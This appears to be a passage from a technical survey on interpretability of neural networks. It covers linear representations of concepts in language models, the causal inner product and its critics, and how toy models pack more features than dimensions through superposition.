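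If researchers may redefine a feature whenever a linear probe fails, however, they can explain away almost any evidence against the hypothesis. Interventions provide a check on this. The labels "mine" and "yours" improved the probe's accuracy, and intervening along the directions found with them also changed the model's moves as predicted.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Nanda and colleagues used the same vectors to read the board and to edit it, but these two tasks can require different vectors. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three notions of linear representation. Under the subspace notion, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", lie along one line. Under the measurement notion, a linear probe can predict the concept. Under the intervention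 notion, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

Park and colleagues connect the three at the point where a language model chooses the next word. The last layer produces a context vector λ, and the model also has a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The product λ · γ is the word's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For any two words, this gives

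log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for all gender pairs are parallel, a single direction predicts the odds within every pair. The subspace notion therefore leads to the measurement notion.

The right direction for reading a concept may be a poor choice for an intervention to change it. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the score for female over male words by 1, but it also raises the score for French over English words by 1, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged.

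Park and colleagues unify the two by replacing the ordinary dot product with what they call the causal inner product, u · Mv. The matrix M is chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, like gender and language, are at right angles. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by M gives (1, −1), the vector for changing gender. Multiplying the language direction (1, 1) by M gives (0, 1), which changes the language without affecting gender. Park and colleagues proved that this works in general if enough concepts can vary independently. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same construction.

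A new inner product is needed because training does not determine the ordinary angles. For example, the concept directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Halving the first coordinate of every word vector and doubling the first coordinate of every context vector leaves all scores and probabilities the same, but the concept directions become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine similarity of −0.6. Parallel differences between words still remain parallel. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that give the same output probabilities or in none of them.

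Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude more broadly from such changes of coordinates that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. When the coordinates of an activation vector double, a steering vector must also double to have the same effect, but a probe's weights must halve to give the same reading. Computers store both as lists of d numbers, and researchers often compare them directly, but the comparison makes sense only relative to a chosen way of measuring angles.

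### Tests in LLaMA-2 and an objection

To estimate M, Park and colleagues assumed that when two concepts can vary independently, knowing the value of one for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary barely helps predict the value of the other. For instance, knowing that the word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Many matrices are consistent with this assumption, and the researchers chose a simple one, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, without a principled reason to prefer it.

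The researchers tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, including grammatical endings, gender, capital cities and translations. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences between the two words in all but one of its word pairs, then checked whether the difference for the remaining pair pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the concept's pairs aligned with its direction much better than random word pairs did. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not. When the researchers added increasing amounts of the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

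Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025), extended the approach to categories such as kinds of animals. It tested more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models and reported further geometric patterns.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that much of this geometry would appear anyway. They also found nearly right angles when they applied the follow-up's method to nonsense categories made of random objects, and when they used word vectors from an untrained model. Even the directions for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

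One reason is that multiplying by the inverse covariance whitens the space, stretching and squeezing it until the word vectors vary equally in every direction. When there are as many dimensions as words, whitening can put all the word vectors exactly at right angles to each other. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters split into two meaningless categories, "bleggs" (a, b and c) and "rubes" (d, e and f). After whitening, the direction that separates bleggs from rubes is at right angles to the difference between a and b. Real vocabularies contain more words than the model has dimensions, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For the Gemma model, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.02.

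The objection undermines right angles as evidence of what a model has learned, but it does not explain why word pairs for the same concept are parallel. Whitening does not align "queen" minus "king" with "woman" minus "man", and random word pairs did not show the same alignment. The steering results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the effect of a steering vector on any word pair at the last layer is a product of vectors, so success with "king" and "queen" follows from the alignment. If two concepts are nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, steering one must also leave the other almost unchanged, whether or not the model learned to separate them.

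### Why linear structure might arise

Networks may represent concepts as directions because directions are easy for neurons to read. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which amounts to projecting them onto a direction. It can therefore read a linear feature in one step, while a nonlinear feature may take extra layers to decode. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear features may emerge for this reason, since matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily pick out a different subset of them. Lee and colleagues consider explanations of this kind largely speculative.

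*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation for the last layer. In its simplified model of language, each word corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

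Their first result concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose a trained model gives the same odds of male to female in all such contexts and for all word pairs. The equation for log odds then implies that

λ · (γ(king) − γ(queen)) = λ · (γ(man) − γ(woman))

for every such context vector λ. The two differences must therefore be identical within the space that these context vectors span, though they may differ outside it. The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, which is often false in real text. For example, the odds that a word refers to a woman depend on the occupation under discussion.

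The second result does not need this condition and concerns contexts that determine the gender. After such a context, words of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training with cross-entropy, the standard loss, keeps pushing the two words of a pair further apart. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on this kind of problem gradually converges to the direction that separates the two types of context by the widest margin. This direction depends only on the context vectors, so "king" and "queen" move apart along the same direction as "man" and "woman".

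The proof of the second result keeps the context vectors fixed and uses a simplified loss with only two contexts, whereas real training changes both sets of vectors at once. But in simulations, Jiang and colleagues found that linear representations emerged even when they generated the relations between concepts at random. They conclude that linearity comes from learning to predict the next word, not from a particular architecture.

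This theory does not explain why some relations are much more linear than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an answer in the training data. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, using a method from Hernandez and colleagues (2024). The method approximates everything the model does between an intermediate layer and the output with one linear map:

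object vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

The subject vector might come from "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and the object vector from the last layer, where the model is about to predict "trumpet". To estimate W, the researchers measured how small changes in the subject vector affect the object vector and averaged the results over eight examples. They then tested whether they could use the map to edit the subject vector so that the model would answer "guitar" instead. Hernandez and colleagues had found that a linear map worked for more than 80 percent of countries and their largest cities but for less than 30 percent of stars and their constellations.

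Merullo and colleagues found that the success of such edits correlated strongly (0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90 percent of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which the researchers had checkpoints from different stages of training, whether a relation crossed the threshold early or late made little difference. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps, so frequent co-occurrence is not necessary.

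These results are correlations, and the researchers did not train models on altered data to test whether frequency causes linearity. The models also recalled facts more accurately when the relation was more linear. Frequent exposure might produce both better recall and a more linear representation, or a linear map might be easier to find for facts the model recalls accurately.

### The mismatch between layers

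The theory and the evidence mostly concern different parts of the network. Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both start from the product of a context vector and a word vector, which a language model computes only at its output. Activations in a middle layer still pass through more attention and MLP layers, so the equation for log odds does not apply to them. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers.

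Yet Lee and colleagues report that linear probing and steering usually work best in the middle of a network. Results for sentiment and toxic language peak there and decline towards the output. Results for political perspective are similar, and a study of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through. Several known nonlinear representations, by contrast, come from final layers. Othello-GPT fits the pattern only partly, because linear probes for "mine" and "yours" are highly accurate by the middle but remain so until the end.

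This is a problem for research that cites the theory to justify linear methods at other layers. Lee and colleagues found that papers often use the hypothesis as a general premise, even when the supporting results concern a different layer or feature. They mention an existing explanation for why middle layers tend to give better representations overall, but it doesn't explain why linear representations are more common there.

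Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different features. The concepts in LLaMA-2 were visible in single words, such as "king" and "queen", and the last layer is used to predict which of those words comes next. Truthfulness and political perspective are properties of whole passages, and a model may represent them most clearly before it predicts the next word. Testing this would require measuring the same features at every layer of the same model. The maps that Merullo and colleagues studied connect middle layers to the last one, but they show only that the computation in between is roughly linear for some facts. They don't explain why a middle layer would represent a concept as a direction.

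## How can a network hold more features than it has dimensions?

A layer with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other. If every feature needed one of these, a model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream could represent only 2,048 features, which seems too few for all the names, topics and grammatical patterns that a language model handles. A network may get around this limit through superposition, which means representing features along overlapping directions. It can still read the features back with little error as long as few of them are active at once.

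*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) counts features as being in superposition only if a single decoder can recover all of them to within a chosen tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

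An early version of the idea concerned words with several meanings. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) argued that the vector of such a word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if every occurrence in the training text were labelled by sense. The researchers recovered the senses with sparse coding, which, like a sparse autoencoder, breaks each vector into a few directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that the most important directions for the word "tie" are close to words about clothing and words about competition results.

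### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so they used artificial ones. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. With probability p, a feature is active and its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, its value is zero. One can think of x as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

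The toy model compresses x into d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

hidden vector = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The hidden vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To read feature i, the model takes the dot product of the hidden vector with wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. Because the model uses the same column to store and read each feature, that column is unambiguously the feature's direction.

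Training minimises the squared difference between each feature and its output, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over all features. Importance represents how much a feature would help a real network with its task. For example, a floppy ear would be an important feature for an image classifier that distinguishes many dog breeds.

Multiplying out the formula splits each output into parts:

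output i = ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + sum over other features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The term with xᵢ is the signal. The sum is the interference, which other active features add because their directions overlap with wᵢ. Interference is zero if wᵢ is at right angles to the directions of all other active features.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with only two dimensions to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was active 20 percent of the time, the model represented four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10 percent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

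Without the ReLU, none of this happens. Adapting an earlier result on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues show that the loss of a linear version behaves like

sum over i of Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + sum over pairs i ≠ j of Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the model represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. A linear model never does better by representing more than d features. Making features rarer does not change this, because even one active feature causes errors in the readings of every feature it overlaps with. Rarity therefore reduces the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from interference together.

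ReLU breaks this link by setting an inactive feature's reading to zero, the correct value, when the interference is negative. Negative interference then does harm only when at least two features are active at once, and the probability of that falls much faster than p.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and a single dimension. Shi and colleagues work it out for features that are either 0 or 1. With W = [1, −1], the features have opposite directions, and the hidden vector is just the number h = x₁ − x₂. The model reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If p is 0.05 and the features are independent, there are four cases:

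| Active features | h | Output | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.9025 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Only the second | −1 | (0, 1) | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.0025 | 2 |

The model makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they then cancel out. Its average error is 2p² = 0.005. If it gave the whole dimension to the first feature and always read the second as zero, the average error would be p = 0.05, ten times as much. Guessing the second feature's average value instead of zero would reduce that error only to 0.0475.

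Sharing gives a lower error when p is below one half, and its advantage grows as the features become rarer. The R² of each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as p falls toward 0.

A linear decoder does much worse. At p = 0.05, the best linear prediction of the first feature is 0.05 + h/2. This gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and −0.45 instead of 0 when only the second is active. A steeper slope would improve the first prediction and worsen the second. The best possible R² is one half, however rare the features are. This limit applies to predicting the feature's value. A linear probe that classifies the first feature as active when h is above 0.5 would be wrong only when both features are active.

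### Three features in two dimensions

With two dimensions, three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three readings before ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the model recovers the feature exactly.

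If the first two features are both active with value 1, each reduces the other's reading by 0.5, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right features are active in the output, but at half their original values. If all three features are active with value 1, their directions add up to (0, 0), so the hidden vector is the same as when no feature is active.

No decoder could correct the error when all three features are equally active, because the hidden vector has lost the information. The error with two active features comes from this particular decoder, since the hidden vector still contains the information. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the difference by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three colours may be present, however, every point corresponds to exactly one mixture,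 so a better decoder could recover both values.

The triangle can also produce less error than the alternatives. For features that are 0 or 1 with p = 0.05, its average error is about 0.0039, compared with 0.005 for putting two features in an opposite pair and giving the third its own dimension, and 0.05 for dropping one feature.

So far, all the interference between features has been negative. In the pentagon some of it is positive, because neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. ReLU does not remove positive interference, so the model also needs a negative bias. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and each bias is −0.45. A feature with value 1 then gives a reading of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours get 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. The bias also weakens faint signals, so a feature with value 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues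 found that their trained pentagon models combined directions longer than 1 with a slight negative bias.

### Dedicated, shared and dropped features

A feature in the toy model can have its own dimension, share dimensions with other features, or not be represented at all. Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram to show when each outcome occurs, much like the charts that show whether water is ice, liquid or steam at a given temperature and pressure. They used two features and one dimension, varied p from 1 to 0.01, and varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

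A simplified calculation with features that are 0 or 1 gives the general shape of the diagram. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second costs I × p, dropping the first costs p, and storing them in opposite directions costs (1 + I) × p². Sharing is cheapest under these conditions:

| Importance of the second feature | Sharing is cheapest if p is below | Cheapest choice otherwise |
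|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | Drop the second feature |
| 1 | 0.5 | Drop either feature |
| 10 | 0.09 | Drop the first feature |

Features are most likely to share a dimension when they are rare and similarly important. If one feature matters much more than the other, they share a dimension only when they are very rare, because sharing causes errors on the important one.

The boundaries in the diagram are sharp because the best arrangement changes abruptly where two loss curves cross, even though the loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with p and I. Elhage and colleagues found these jumps both by training models and by calculating the losses directly. They got similar diagrams for three features in two dimensions.

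The diagram also depends on details of the model. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, about a version without biases. If both features are important and often active, W can end up close to [0.71, 0.71], with both features pointing in the same direction. Each output is then the average of the two features, which doesn't distinguish them but is a reasonable guess at either when both are usually active. This "confused feature" arrangement does not fit any of the three outcomes.

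In larger models, the least important features are the first to share dimensions. In a model with 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, the most important features had their own dimensions until all features became very rare. Elhage and colleagues also tested the effect of a single feature's frequency, starting from five equally rare features arranged as a pentagon. When one feature became more common, the other features' directions moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

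A model may drop some features and keep others even when all of them are equally important and equally common. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 such features, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one represented by directions of ordinary length and the other left with directions of almost zero length. As the researchers added dimensions, the model represented more features, until at a critical width it represented them all. It represented more than d features both below and above that width, so narrow layers used superposition too.

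Dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss. Representing one adds to the loss through interference with the other represented features, but this amount falls as the layer gets wider. In a narrow layer, the model therefore does better by representing some features well than by representing all of them badly. Guo and colleagues also tried features that differed in how often they were active. The model represented the common ones first and gave them more of the space. This lowered the loss, but the model needed a wider layer before it represented every feature.

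### How much of a dimension does a feature get?

A feature that shares its dimensions has, in a sense, only a fraction of a dimension to itself. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines this fraction as the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / sum over all features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so the capacity is 1 if no other direction overlaps with wᵢ, and it falls as the overlaps grow. A feature that the model does not represent has a capacity of zero. For directions of length one, the simplest arrangements have these capacities:

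| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 / (1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 |

In every row, the capacities of all the features add up to d, the number of dimensions. The same paper proves that the total can never exceed d. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as "feature dimensionality", though with a formula that looks different.

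When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at particular fractions, including the three in the table for shared features. Opposite pairs were especially common and persisted over a wide range of p. The features formed small groups at right angles to each other, so a feature could interfere only with members of its own group. For example, five features in three dimensions might form a triangle and an opposite pair, with a total capacity of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. During training, the loss dropped suddenly as some features jumped from one fraction to another.

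Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* gives some support for this. Its model has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features instead of copying them, and all the features that share dimensions form one large group without a simple shape. This matters for interpretability because researchers could choose axes that each mix only a few features if the groups were small, but every axis would mix many features in one large group.

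Because that model is simpler to analyse, the researchers could calculate exactly how the best solution divides the available capacity among features. The model gives capacity to whichever feature reduces the loss most per unit of capacity, until a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. This leaves the most important features with a full dimension each and the least important with none.

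Whether features share dimensions in this model depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much rare, large values dominate a quantity. For a quantity with an average of zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, or 36 at p = 0.05. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, each extra bit of capacity helps at least as much as the one before, so the best solution gives the d most important features a full dimension each and drops the rest. Above 3, each extra bit helps less than the one before, so it is better to spread capacity over more features.

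More features share dimensions when features are rarer. A feature gets a fraction of a dimension if its importance lies between the level needed for a full dimension and 2/(kurtosis − 1) times that level. The lower limit is 25 percent of the upper one at p = 0.2, where the kurtosis is 9, and about 6 percent at p = 0.05. The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to this model, and Shi and colleagues warn against applying it to others without checking the assumptions. They also note that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions. A feature with a capacity of 1/2 may be easy or hard to read, depending on the decoder and on which other features are active.

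Sharing dimensions can also make a model easier to fool. If an important feature overlaps slightly with many others, an attacker can make small changes to all of them, and the interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues tested this with changes of up to a tenth of the average size of an input. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to such weaknesses in real networks, for which there are other good explanations.

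### Features that occur together

In the examples so far, features are active independently of one another, but real features are often correlated. A text that mentions December is more likely than others to mention Christmas, and a sentence in French is rarely also in Japanese.

Features that never occur together are the easiest to combine. In the example with two features in one dimension, mistakes happened only when both were active, so opposite directions work perfectly for features that are never active together. Elhage and colleagues found that their models did place such features opposite each other. For features that always occur together, opposite directions would be the worst choice, because the two would cancel each other out. The models placed these features at right angles if there was room, and otherwise in similar directions.

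The model had ten dimensions for 20 features, which were split into two sets of ten. All the features in a set were active at the same times. The model kept the features within each set nearly at right angles, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets. If real networks do the same, the features active in a particular kind of text might barely interfere with each other, even in a layer with far more features than dimensions.

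If there is too little room to give a pair of correlated features even neighbouring directions, the model merges them, representing their sum and ignoring their difference. Elhage and colleagues trained a model on three such pairs in two dimensions. When the features were active less than 5 percent of the time, the model represented all six. As the features became active more often, the pairs merged one by one, and above about 25 percent all three had merged. Merging is a different response to a shortage of dimensions because it leaves the model with fewer, coarser features, as in Cammarata's smaller image classifiers.

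Prieto and colleagues argue that interference can be useful when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value, and both have the direction 0.71 in a layer with one dimension. The output for the first feature is then 0.5 x₁ + 0.5 x₂, which equals x₁. The second term is interference, but it supplies half of the correct value, so a linear decoder gets the right answer without a ReLU. If the first feature did occur alone, though, the model would output half its value for both features.

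To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as the features. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. The features were therefore correlated as words are in real text, but the researchers still knew exactly what the features were.

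Interference can help a model recover a feature, as it did with the word "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model hardly recovered it. In real passages, its R² was above 0.5, because related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, raised the model's output for the word. In 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the model recovered the word better with the rest of the passage than without it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false positive.

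Correlations also affected how the directions were arranged. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and in a model with 1,000 dimensions the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words appear with, so "December" added to the reading for "Christmas". But when a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled out. No two of the months' directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In non-linear superposition, the decoder needs something like a ReLU. By their test, a model with 800 dimensions represented the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition.

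Helpful interference was more prominent in very narrow layers and in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights also common in language model training. One reason is that helpful interference needs smaller weights. If a model relies on ReLU to remove interference, each represented feature needs a direction of about length one, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of represented features. If the model relies on correlations instead, the squared lengths need to add up only to the number of dimensions. In the models trained on Wikipedia, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

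Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that correlated features ended up side by side, so the later result extends their account. It also undermines the assumption that a network always keeps its feature directions as far apart as it can. Researchers have found clusters of related features in language models too, which would be odd if interference were only noise. Prieto and colleagues showed that correlations can produce such clusters in a small autoencoder, but they do not yet have a full theory of when helpful interference dominates.

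### What the toy model takes for granted

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. It is weaker evidence of how common superposition is in real networks, because several of its assumptions make superposition more likely or easier to recognise.

The toy model's task is to copy every feature, whereas a layer in a language model only has to pass on what later layers need. As Shi and colleagues note, a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. A real network might therefore tolerate more interference than the toy model for some features and less for others.

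The hidden layer is linear, so it is more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and its neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer. But copying does not require a ReLU there, and when that layer had biases, training made them positive, so the neurons behaved linearly. A more realistic test needs a task that requires the neurons to compute something.

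The features also have simple statistics. In most of the experiments, they are independent and equally rare. Elhage and colleagues say that spreading the feature values evenly between 0 and 1 was an arbitrary choice, and that a distribution with many small values and a few large ones would be just as natural. The Wikipedia experiments replace the artificial correlations with real ones, but their features are still single words that are either present or absent.

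The model also stores features as directions by design, since its hidden vector is Wx. It therefore cannot provide evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, or show what a network would do if it could represent a feature along a curve.

Most importantly, the researchers chose the features before training, so they can look up the direction of feature i in column i of W and count the columns with nonzero length. A language model has no such matrix, so researchers have to propose a list of features and estimate their directions from the activations. The number of features and the amount of overlap they find depend on that list. The difficulty extends to the weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat connections that arise from interference as a central obstacle to going from explaining single outputs to explaining a whole model.

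## How many features fit in a layer, and do trained networks pack them in?

A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Researchers usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result in high-dimensional geometry, for this fact. One can see why it holds by choosing directions of length one at random. The chance that the dot product of two such directions is larger than ε in size is at most about 2e^(−dε²/2). Among n directions there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is at most

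n² e^(−dε²/2)

If this number is below one, at least one choice of n directions has no such pair. The number stays below one for n up to about e^(dε²/4), which grows exponentially with d.

With 2,048 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.2, the formula allows about 780 million directions, and doubling the dimensions squares that number. But the growth starts slowly. With overlaps of up to 0.1, the same formula guarantees only 167 directions in 2,048 dimensions, fewer than the 2,048 that fit at exact right angles.

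The number of directions that fit in a layer is a poor guide to the number of features a network can use, because the layer has to represent several features at once and the errors from their overlaps can add up. Suppose a network reads a feature with a dot product while five others are fully active, each overlapping with it by 0.2. If the five errors have the same sign, they add up to 1, as much as the reading of a fully active feature.

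### How much must directions overlap?

Once features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. For n directions of length one, the squared overlaps satisfy

sum over all i ≠ j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − d)/d

The proof uses the n × n matrix of all dot products, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal n/d. That minimum is n²/d. Subtracting n for the diagonal leaves a minimum of n(n − d)/d for the off-diagonal entries.

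The pentagon from the toy model reaches this minimum. With five directions in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, each with a squared overlap of 0.095, and two at 144 degrees, each with 0.655. The squared overlaps sum to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in total.

Dividing the bound by the number of terms, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible average. The largest overlap can't be below the square root of that average, a limit known as the Welch bound:

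largest overlap ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

The Welch bound for the pentagon is 0.61, but its largest overlap is 0.81, so the pentagon minimises the total overlap but not the largest one. The triangle minimises both. Only equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps equally, reach the Welch bound, and they contain at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, which is three in two dimensions.

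When the number of features n is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d, which is also the typical overlap of random directions. Such a network therefore cannot reduce its average squared overlap much below that of random directions, although training can affect which features overlap.

The reading error depends on the decoder, so overlap alone does not determine it. Shi and colleagues compare linear readouts for independent features with equal variance and an average of zero. In the pentagon, reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature, compared with 5 times for always guessing zero. Multiplying every reading by 2/5 lowers the error to 3 times the variance, the lowest any linear readout can achieve for such features.

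### What the decoder can read

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a fixed linear probe can recover each value from that vector. They ask how wide a layer must be to satisfy both when at most k of n features are active. They require the probes' error to stay below ε for every combination of k features and all values between −1 and 1.

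If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add an error of at most ε. Replacing ε with ε/k in the calculation for random directions shows that a width proportional to k² log n is enough. For a fixed k, a layer can therefore still hold exponentially many features in its width, but only a limited number can be active at once.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), so this is close to the best possible. Showing that some feature directions must overlap is not enough to prove this bound, because a probe need not point along its own feature's direction. For example, even if the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap heavily, a cat probe at right angles to the happy direction still reads "cat" perfectly.

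The proof instead uses the table of every probe's response to every feature. In a narrow layer this table has low rank, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. The same holds for every large subset of the features, so large off-diagonal entries must be common. If the layer is too narrow, some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating k of those features together pushes the error above ε.

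A decoder from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements, needs much less width. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every k-sparse input exactly at a width of order k log(n/k). It avoids much of the interference by fitting all the feature values together. If "dog" alone accounts for the vector, the decoder gives "cat" a value of zero, even though the two directions overlap.

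A layer has far more storage space than it needs to record which features are active, so storage doesn't limit the linear readout. Specifying which 30 of a million features are active takes about 490 bits, while a layer of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. The extra width makes the features easy to read in one step.

A linear readout can also manage with less width if it may occasionally fail. In the worst case, all k errors have the same sign and their sum grows in proportion to k. For a typical input, positive and negative errors partly cancel and the sum grows only like √k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, used this to prove that random directions suffice for any fixed set of k active features if

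d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

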